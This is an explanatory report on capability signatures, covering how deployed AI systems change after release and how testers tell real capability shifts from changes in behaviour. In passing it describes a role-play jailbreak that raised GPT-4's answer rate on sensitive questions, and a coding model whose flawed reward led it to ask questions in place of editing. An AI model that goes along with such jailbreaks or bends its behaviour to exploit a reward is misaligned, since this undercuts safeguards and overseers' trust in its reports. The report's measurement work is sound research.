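# Capability signatures: detecting changes in what an AI system can do after deployment

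## What can change in an AI system after release

Before releasing a large AI system, developers measure how well it writes software, does mathematics or answers questions on dangerous subjects such as pathogens. They publish many of the results in a document usually called a system card or model card. Developers choose safeguards partly based on these results, and regulators and customers rely on them too. But the results describe the system as it was when tested. Afterwards, the developer may retrain it, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools, and users may find better ways to use it.

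In this report, a capability signature is a pattern in test scores or another measured signal, and a change in that pattern counts as evidence that what the system can do has changed. The literature has no settled definition of the term. The changes a signature would need to detect depend on which parts of a system can change and who can change them.

### The parts of a deployed system

A product such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a model, a neural network whose responses depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the developer adjusts them until the network predicts a very large body of text well. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again so that the model follows instructions, refuses some requests and reasons through hard problems. After that, the developer stops adjusting the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains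 that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on them.

Few users use the model alone. The provider places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models, screen requests and answers and block some of them. A harness (some authors write "scaffold") is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and retries. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search or a debugger. Inference compute is the computing power used to produce an answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, or "thinking", before they reply, and more reasoning generally improves the answer but raises the price. Testers measure the resulting performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

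Programmers request a model by name through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or it may be an alias, which the provider can later point to a different version.

### A coding assistant over six months

Suppose that a company releases a coding assistant in January, after thorough tests, and publishes the scores.

In February the company raises the amount of thinking its assistant does by default. The assistant can now fix some bugs that it couldn't before, though its weights haven't changed since January. Companies also lower this setting. In March 2026 Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its coding assistant, from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that it felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change five weeks later.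 Anthropic describes these changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

In March our company adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, and tightens a filter on questions about breaking into computers. Even a one-line prompt change can lower a system's performance. On 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code that capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. When its engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two models, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the model weights stayed the same throughout.

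In April the assistant gets web search and a debugger. Tools can make a large difference to what a system can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw that nobody had yet reported. They call such improvements "non-model gains" because the underlying model doesn't have to improve.

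In May, the company begins sending simple requests to a smaller model to save money. Developers can also reroute requests when they retire a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek withdrew its V4 Flash model in September 2026 and, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), temporarily sent requests that used the old name to its successor, V4.1 Flash.

In June the company post-trains its model again and serves the new weights under the old name. DeepSeek did so on 31 July 2026: the new V4-Flash had the same architecture and size as the preview version and differed only in its post-training, yet the company reported agent benchmark results far above those of V4-Pro-Preview, another of its models. On 17 October it replaced V4.1 Flash in the same manner, five weeks after that model's release. The reported score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, went from 31.2 to 42.3.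 (DeepSeek named the harness behind the October figure and not the one behind the September figure, so some of the rise may have come from there.)

Customers can discover new capabilities in a system even when the provider has changed nothing and so has nothing to announce. For example, a customer may find that an assistant can solve problems it fails in a single run if it attempts the task several times and then combines the attempts. Goemans and colleagues describe a case in which one such technique, recursive self-aggregation, brought a small open model with four billion weights level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Developers try to anticipate such methods when they test, but they cannot predict every use.

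The assistant has also kept notes on each customer's code, and by June it avoids mistakes that it made in January.

### Model, system and surface

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes after deployment into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights, including quantization, which stores them at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. The system layer covers changes to the prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and inference budgets that surround the model. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and the substitution of one model for another mid-session.

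| Change to the assistant | Layer | Different weights? |
|---|---|---|
| More thinking by default | System | No |
| New line in the system prompt, stricter filter | System | No |
| Web search and debugger | System | No |
| Simple requests go to a smaller model | System, or surface if the switch comes in mid-session | Yes, for those requests |
| Second round of post-training | Model | Yes |
| Notes on each customer's code | System | No |
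| Customers' own methods | None of the three | No |

Most of the rows are in the system layer, but Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks apply mainly to the model. The last row shows a limit of the scheme, which covers what providers do but not what users find. The surface layer is slightly out of place because a standing difference between an app and an API isn't an event, but the difference matters to anyone who tests one and draws conclusions about the other.

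A promise to keep a model's weights fixed does not cover the rest of the system. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a model ID stay the same for as long as the ID exists. It adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. A customer who notices a difference under the same ID therefore has reason to suspect the infrastructure first.

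### Stored memory and continual learning

The assistant's notes are stored memory, which is text in a database that the harness looks up and adds to the model's input. Continual learning here means changing the model's weights during use, though the term's meaning varies. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts "continual learning" in quotation marks and predicts that better memory alone will make a prosaic version of it quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

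Memory can raise performance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) connected two frozen-weight models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, to an external store that condenses each finished task into short written rules. The models started at about the same success rate with and without the store. The rate then rose as the store filled, but stayed flat for models that could only search a fixed set of documents. The paper comes from a vendor, The Memory Company, so an independent replication would be welcome. If the result holds, two copies of the same snapshot can differ in what they accomplish because one has been in use longer.

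The difference between saved notes and updated weights matters for safety because an operator can delete a bad note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues. The essay imagines a coding assistant whose weights update as users accept or reject its suggestions. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and over six months it gets better at exploiting them. Users, most of them with honest motives, push back when it refuses, so it refuses less. Both changes happen without an attack or a decision by the developer, and the original evaluation no longer describes the assistant's skill or its refusals.

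The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting: a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Goemans and colleagues say this is why current language models are largely static. Stored memory is common in deployed products. Claude, for example, keeps information from past chats in a separate database, according to Transformer. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that frontier models, the most capable at the time, did not yet use continual learning at scale. Anthropic's guarantee that its own models' weights stay fixed is consistent with that judgment.

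The nearest case in commercial use is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into a reward signal. It uses this signal to adjust all the model's weights, runs its own tests to catch serious regressions, and deploys the result. In a comparison on live users, the proportion of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

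Composer's weights don't change during a conversation, so Cursor is still training, testing and deploying in sequence, but very quickly. For an outside tester, this is much like continual learning, since a week of testing could span more than thirty versions. Composer's behaviour has also drifted in ways that Cursor did not intend. At one point the reward did not penalise the model for code it hadn't written, and it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the editing rate had fallen, and changed the reward. An observer who saw only that fall might have concluded that the model had lost some ability to edit.

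Other firms sell the loop as a service. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory automatically retrains open models on data about how they perform in a customer's applications. Research goes further than these products. On 27 October 2026, Google Research published a "sleep framework" in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it learned in use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as a design that may or may not ship. In a November 2026 preprint, an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, and its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), three smaller versions made no edit or damaged themselves, and no one appears to have replicated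 the work.

### Silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. An unannounced change to a safety classifier counts, even if the model's weights stay the same.

Their main example is the alias deepseek-chat. Between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, DeepSeek documented ten releases under that name, from V2-0517 to V3.2. Some of the changes were large. By DeepSeek's own figures, the March 2025 release raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. DeepSeek described a September 2025 release as a repair that kept the model's original capabilities, then replaced it a week later. In April 2026 it moved the name to V4-Flash and planned to retire the name that July. These changes were not strictly silent, because DeepSeek announced them.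 But a business that wrote "deepseek-chat" into its software in May 2024 and never read the change log would have run eleven different models by the end of April 2026 without changing its code.

To find out how much outsiders can generally learn, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, and seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, that serve models from several developers. The scorecard has 29 questions for the companies, such as whether a changelog describes changes in behaviour or only new launches, and four more for the hosts. A single rater answered them using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so the study doesn't show how closely a second rater would have agreed.

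The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. Six of the seven hosts met three of their four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. These totals add together rather unlike things, from notice periods to random seeds, and the individual items are more informative:

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
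| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| An evaluation that names the pinned snapshot it tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match a served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Providers publish evaluations, often long ones, but do not clearly link them to the products they sell. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which of them OpenAI tested. Only Anthropic names its snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall call even this partial, because some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest values across several internal versions. The model name returned with an API response is the provider's own assertion, and customers cannot check that the weights,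 system prompt and classifiers behind the response match those in the evaluation.

One host, Replicate, does better by labeling each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its content, so that a tester can later confirm that the content has not changed. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that the missing link is technically feasible. That seems less certain than they suggest for a closed system with routers and filters in front of the model. Outside testers also face a legal obstacle, since six of the nine providers have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover it.

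The scorecard measures disclosure at one point in time and does not count silent updates. The paper warns against reading a low score as evidence of misconduct. It also proposes conditions under which a provider would have to disclose a change or test again, but such rules work only if someone notices the change, which can be hard even for the developer. When complaints about Claude Code began in early March 2026, Anthropic had full access to its own system but at first could not reproduce the faults in its evaluations or its staff's daily use. Outsiders have only the API and the published scores to tell whether the system in use is still the one that was tested, and some researchers have begun to build statistical tests from these.

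## Capability, performance and behaviour

A statistical test run through an API can show that a system answers or scores differently than it did last month. Concluding that the system can now do more or less requires a further inference, which depends on what "can" means for a machine.

Behaviour is what a system does in response to a given input, whether or not it could do otherwise. Performance is the score it obtains on a given test, run in a given way. Capability is what it would reliably succeed at if directed at the task, under stated conditions and budgets. For example, a model's refusal to write a phishing email is behaviour. If the model refuses every request in a phishing test that counts refusals as failures, its performance is zero. Neither the refusal nor the score is enough to determine whether the model is capable of writing a convincing phishing email.

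The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in 1965 between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity is used on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a language model without post-training can track somebody's false belief. The model may fail to answer in the required format, yet the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it has the competence. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), extra task demands and limits on computation can also hold performance below competence.

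Some researchers define capability by observed performance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. A single failure is therefore weak evidence, since it might come from ambiguous wording or a parsing fault. Capability is easier to measure under this definition, but a model that refuses every question about pathogens would count as incapable because it refuses so consistently. This classification would mislead anyone worried about users who get around the refusals.

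### The conditional account

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". They start from a simpler account, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. On this account, a model that fails with a bad prompt may still have the capability, because it may succeed under other conditions. But the account also wrongly counts accidental successes as capabilities. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding the numbers.

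So Harding and Sharadin also require that there be background conditions under which the model reliably succeeds at X, across the relevant questions, whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X. By "trying" they mean only that this is the best explanation of the output, and they don't claim that language models have intentions.

Their test for trying has two parts. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and should stay the same when the change doesn't matter. For addition, a tester might replace 23 with 24, which should change the answer, and then replace the plus sign with the word "plus", which should not. The model that prints 57 on command fails the first part. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even when it happens to output 57. An evaluator runs many questions under several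 sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for instance, any change to the input matters, so the second part of the test can't be applied. If only a few outputs pass the filter, the result rests on little evidence. In such cases, they suggest examining the model's internal workings.

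Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, examine the view that an ability is a disposition to succeed when trying, and find that it shares some problems with earlier conditional accounts. One problem for conditional accounts is an agent who would succeed if she tried, but who cannot try. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case for AI, in which safety training is so perfect that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. One repair is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a model that only produces text, Harding and Sharadin would measure availability by the probability of the outputs that count as that action. Ability then comes in degrees and depends on how many samples someone can draw,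 since an output with a one-in-a-million chance is within reach of someone who can draw several million.

### How reliable, and which system?

Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold for reliability, because it depends on the capability. For hate speech, a single success may be a concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a task within a computing budget. Above the upper threshold, the model can do the task and its successes are not lucky guesses. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, the model can't do the task. The model sometimes solves tasks that fall between the two, and these matter a good deal for safety. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. That's enough for an attacker who can check each result, so a claim about capability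 should include the number of attempts allowed.

A capability claim should also specify what has the capability. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else, including the sampling method, as background conditions. They regard this as largely a convention, since a component that stays fixed in every evaluation can reasonably count as part of the model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate a system's identity conditions, such as its version and architecture, from its operational context, which includes tools, settings and the inference budget. Claims about the model alone and about the whole deployed system are both legitimate, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

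To detect change using the conditional account, a tester has to fix the conditions and budgets before comparing a model's abilities in, say, January and June. Harding and Sharadin require only that some suitable conditions exist. Taken literally, this would mean that a model already has every ability that some future harness could bring out, so the arrival of that harness would not change the model's abilities.

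### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The difference between capability and behaviour became the subject of a public dispute in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number, such as 17,077, was prime. The first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy on this task had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had degraded the model to save money, which the company denied, and the paper seemed to confirm their suspicion.

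In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed that all 500 test numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". In most cases the models didn't carry out the calculation. In one answer, the March snapshot listed the divisors to check, then gave a result without dividing by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all the snapshots were equally bad at the task and that their default guess had changed.

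A puzzle from the philosophy of ability has much the same structure. Ten miners are trapped in either shaft A or shaft B. A rescuer can block only one shaft against rising water and doesn't know where the miners are. One rescuer would choose A because he likes the letter, and another would choose B. If the miners are in A, a simple conditional account implies that the first rescuer can save them and the second can't, though neither knows more than the other. Schwarz, in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*, finds no useful sense of "can" in which that is true. A commenter replied with the case of two people in a maze, one of whom happens to use a rule that works there. It seems natural to say that only she can get out, and Schwarz agreed. On a test containing only primes, the two snapshots are like the two rescuers. Harding and Sharadin's version seems to avoid the problem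 if the tester includes some composites, because a guess that stays the same when the number changes from prime to composite fails their test for trying.

In a revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, which is close to chance. The June snapshot called nearly every number composite. Its errors imply that it was right on 99.8% of the composites and only 2.4% of the primes, the latter unchanged from the first version.

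The March score could come from a real ability to recognise primes or from a crude rule. About two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so a system that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts, and only about one composite in twenty would pass that filter. The two results are therefore compatible, because the March snapshot may have identified the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

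The revised paper's more informative finding concerns step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought, in which the prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning first. Chen and colleagues ran the prime test with and without this request. They did the same with a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.)

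| GPT-4 accuracy | March, no steps requested | March, steps requested | June, no steps requested | June, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the prime test by 24.4 percentage points in March but only 0.1 in June, because the June snapshot did not follow the request. Its answers on that test averaged 3.9 characters, down from 638.3 in March. Without the request, the two snapshots' scores were much closer, and the June snapshot scored slightly higher on the happy numbers test.

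The coding test had a similar flaw. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it ran exactly as written, and GPT-4's score fell from 52% for the March snapshot to 10% for the June snapshot. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June snapshot was merely adding text around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed that text in a revised version of their paper, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%.

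Chen and colleagues found a change in behaviour. Under fixed prompts, the June snapshot responded very differently and often ignored instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes can break software built on the API, but their evidence shows that the collapse on primes was not evidence of lost mathematical ability. They also argued that capability should stay largely the same between updates because models acquire it in pre-training. This was an assumption, and it looks less safe now that DeepSeek has reported large gains from post-training alone.

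The dispute also does not show that the June snapshot had kept all of its earlier ability. Its answer on primes hardly ever depended on the number, so Harding and Sharadin's procedure would discard nearly all of its outputs and produce no conclusion. To reach one, a tester would need a prompt that made the June snapshot write out its steps again, and could then compare its results with the March snapshot's.

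### Five hard cases

In everyday language, it is unclear whether the following changes alter what a system can do. Distinguishing the model from the deployed system makes this easier to decide.

| Change | Capability of the model | Capability of the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal filter | Same | Lower, to the extent that users can't get around it |
| A browser | Same | Higher on tasks that need the web |
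| Twice the thinking budget | Same at any given budget | Higher, unless users could already raise the budget |
| Test answers in the training data | Higher only on the leaked questions | Higher only on the leaked questions |
| Routing to a stronger model | Same for each model | Higher on the rerouted requests |

**A refusal filter.** Philosophers often compare abilities with dispositions such as fragility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, and in the same way, Harding and Sharadin say, a perfect filter would mask the model's ability without removing it. The system as deployed would have lost the ability, but real filters leak. Refusals in general are a poor guide to what a determined user can obtain. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of Chen and colleagues' 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt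 that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, it answered 78% and 31%. (These figures count answers and don't show whether the answers were any good.)

Giving the assistant a browser lets it report this morning's news, which it can't do without web access. The model's weights stay the same, so the new capability belongs to the system as a whole. Harding and Sharadin allow that sufficiently complex scaffolding might as well count as a new model, but users can do the same things with it whichever label applies.

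Suppose a provider doubles a model's default thinking budget. If customers could always choose the budget through the API, their system can do nothing new, and only its performance at the default setting has risen. Users of an app with a fixed budget get a more capable system. Evaluators can distinguish these situations by scoring the system at several budgets, but not from one score at the default setting.

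**Leaked answers.** Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who seems to detect forged Ming vases but has only memorised which of the test vases are forgeries. He would be useful to an auctioneer who sent him only those vases, but he has no general ability to detect forgeries. A model that has memorised a benchmark is in the same position. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) looked for signs that models had been exposed to benchmarks and found that six of the nine it could test worked differently for models from different release years. Leaks are one possible cause. But leaving out those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, so suspicious benchmarks don't necessarily ruin an overall comparison.

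If the provider routes hard questions to a stronger model under the old name, customers have a more capable system although neither model has changed. A tester would be wrong to report that "the model improved", and the safety evaluation of the original model doesn't cover the stronger model's answers.

### What a capability signature must do

Some authors use "signature" for a mark of identity. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, show that the log-probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, which identifies the model that produced them. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) combines the correctness of answers with their length, style and reasoning structure to tell which model is responding. Both methods could help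 expose the routing in the fifth case. But they only identify the model, and a different model may be no more capable than the old one.

A capability signature has to show whether ability has changed. It may be a pattern in a capability profile (a set of estimates, one for each ability) or in another signal, and it must meet two requirements, with names borrowed from medical testing:

- **Sensitivity:** the signature moves when capability moves.
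- **Specificity:** the signature stays still when capability stays still, even if tone, format or willingness to answer has changed.

GPT-4's score on the primes-only test had very poor specificity, since it fell by 95 points when the default guess changed. A total score can also lack sensitivity. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some changes corrected errors and others introduced them, so they partly cancelled out in the total.

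### From a changed score to a changed capability

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply validity theory, the study of what test scores entitle people to conclude, to machine learning. They argue that scores support a substantial conclusion only together with further assumptions, for which the researcher must supply evidence. Even the modest inference from a set of test questions to new questions of the same kind normally requires that the test data be independent of the model, that the questions be independent draws from one distribution, and that there be enough of them. A claim about change over time compares two measurements, and it needs four premises:

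1. The test measures the ability on both occasions.
2. The scoring is unchanged.
3. The difference exceeds noise.
4. Elicitation was equally effective both times.

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, sampling, computing budget or fine-tuning that a tester uses to get a system to show what it can do. An equation in Jo and Wilson (2026), *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, shows how it gets mixed up with ability. They write the score on a test item *i* as

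φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the underlying ability on that item, s is the effect of the question's phrasing, r the effect of settings such as sampling temperature, g the effect of context such as the system prompt, and εᵢ random error. The dots stand for further influences. Subtracting the first occasion from the second gives

Δφᵢ = Δθᵢ + Δs + Δr + Δg + … + Δεᵢ

The change in score equals the change in ability only if the other terms are zero or cancel out. Using the same prompt and settings both times doesn't guarantee this, because s, r and g describe how a particular model responds to phrasing, settings and context, and an updated model can respond differently.

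The 2023 data show how each premise can fail. The primes-only test violated the first because it measured a default guess. Leaked answers violate it too, and are more deceptive because the test may have been sound when first used. Automatic grading doesn't prevent these failures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that an agent's 82% on a benchmark doesn't mean it has 82% of the intended capability, because someone must still show that the grader's rule captures that capability. Chen and colleagues' original rule for grading code was perfectly consistent, yet it recorded a steep fall while the share of correct programs, if anything, rose.

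GPT-3.5's coding results show how a change in scoring can mislead. Its March answers scored 22% as written, and its June answers scored 48% after Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code. Comparing those two scores suggests a gain of 26 points. With the text removed both times, the gain is 2 points, from 46% to 48%.

GPT-3.5 answered 27% of opinion-survey questions differently in June than in March. This would mean little if its answers varied as much between runs of the same snapshot, so Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice and found disagreement of only 2.8% for March and 7.0% for June. The coding test is weak evidence that GPT-4 improved, because it had only 50 problems and the rise from 52% to 70% amounts to nine more solutions.

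The fourth premise is the hardest to check. Chen and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a standard harness that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example they examined, the March snapshot had found the right answer, but the harness rejected it for having the wrong format. The same harness suited the June snapshot better, so the higher score is not clear evidence of a large new capability.

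The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the best performance that feasible elicitation would obtain. The fourth premise is that this gap was the same size both times. The score can rise without any new capability if the gap shrank, and it can stay the same despite a real gain if the gap grew. Testers see only the score they obtained, so they have to estimate the gap by trying to elicit better performance.

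## Building a capability profile

Suppose a coding assistant scores 80% on a programming test and 60% on a biology test in January. In June, it scores 60% on programming and 80% on biology. Its average is 70% both times, so a tester who looked only at the average would report no change, even though the assistant has become worse at its main job and may now need stricter safeguards on questions about pathogens. A capability profile would show both changes because it records each score separately.

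A list of benchmark scores is a start, but it makes a poor profile because each score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the model. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average barely helps predict whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even one the tester knows is very easy. Benchmarks also mix abilities. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also places considerable demands on several other abilities, so a lower score could have many causes.

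Researchers have built better profiles in three main ways: from written difficulty scales, from patterns in many AI models' scores, and from statistical models that combine such scales with estimates of uncertainty.

### Scales of demand

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method developed by Zhou and colleagues, rates every test item for how much of each ability it requires, then finds the level of demand at which a model begins to fail. They posted the paper in 2025 and, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, *Nature* published it in 2026.

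The ratings follow 18 written rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday facts. The last two cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, tests or online, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete it. A separate figure shows how hard the answer is to guess, such as 75% for a four-option question.

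Each rubric runs from 0, where the item doesn't need the ability at all, to 5 or above. For knowledge, the levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues extended this into a rule of thumb meant to make levels comparable across all the scales. About one person in 10^(l−1) can meet a demand at level *l*, so one in ten can at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. The rule doesn't always fit. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne task, which asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away, may be at level 4 for modelling minds, but most children can answer correctly by about the age of five.

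Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the items because rating thousands by hand would be slow. For each rating, they gave it the rubric, with three example items per level, and asked it to reason step by step before choosing a number. It rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items for each rubric, with three people per item, and then discussed their ratings to reach a consensus. On an index where 0.7 conventionally counts as good agreement, the people averaged 0.83 with one another before the discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with the consensus. (Elsewhere the paper calls the 0.86 a rank correlation, which is a different measure.) The index is lenient, because by its usual formula two raters who differed by one level on every item would still score about 0.83 on a six-level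 scale. The ratings therefore seem good enough to separate easy items from hard ones, but a one-level difference on a single item means little.

The tester then runs a model on all the items and plots its success rate against the demand for one ability at a time. Some items are hard for unrelated reasons, so at each level the tester keeps only those whose other demands are no higher than that level. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 items. Success usually falls as demand rises, and the tester fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the points. The ability score is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%, where the model has an even chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, scored 4.3 for natural sciences.

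An ability score depends less than an average does on which items are in the test. Llama's average on the natural science items was 62%. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, the average would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability score would stay the same.

To explain how a profile can predict failure, Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with four abilities, at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The item doesn't require the first or fourth ability, and the system easily meets the third demand. But the item requires level 4 of the second ability, and the system has only level 2, so the system will probably fail. The comparison also explains the failure and implies that a new version with the second ability at level 5 would probably succeed.

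Zhou and colleagues made their actual predictions with a more flexible method, a random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained one for each of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, to predict the model's success on an item from the item's 18 demand levels and how hard its answer was to guess. They compared this with two classifiers that used the text of the question instead, a random forest using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion weights. The table gives the probability that each classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

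| Items to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels predicted success no better than the fine-tuned Llama, but their classifier trained in seconds, while Llama needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor. They did better than Llama on unfamiliar benchmarks. Their predicted probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, with an average gap of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unfamiliar benchmarks. Prediction accuracy dropped more on unfamiliar benchmarks for some models than for others. It fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, OpenAI's strongest model in the study.

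The profiles also separated two kinds of progress that an average score would have combined. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling minds. The finding about modelling minds is tentative because only about 300 items tested that ability.

### Latent factors

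ADeLe takes the difficulty of an item from a rubric. Item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing, infers it from the results. Roughly, an item is hard if only people who do well on the rest of the test can solve it. In a common version of the theory, the probability of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

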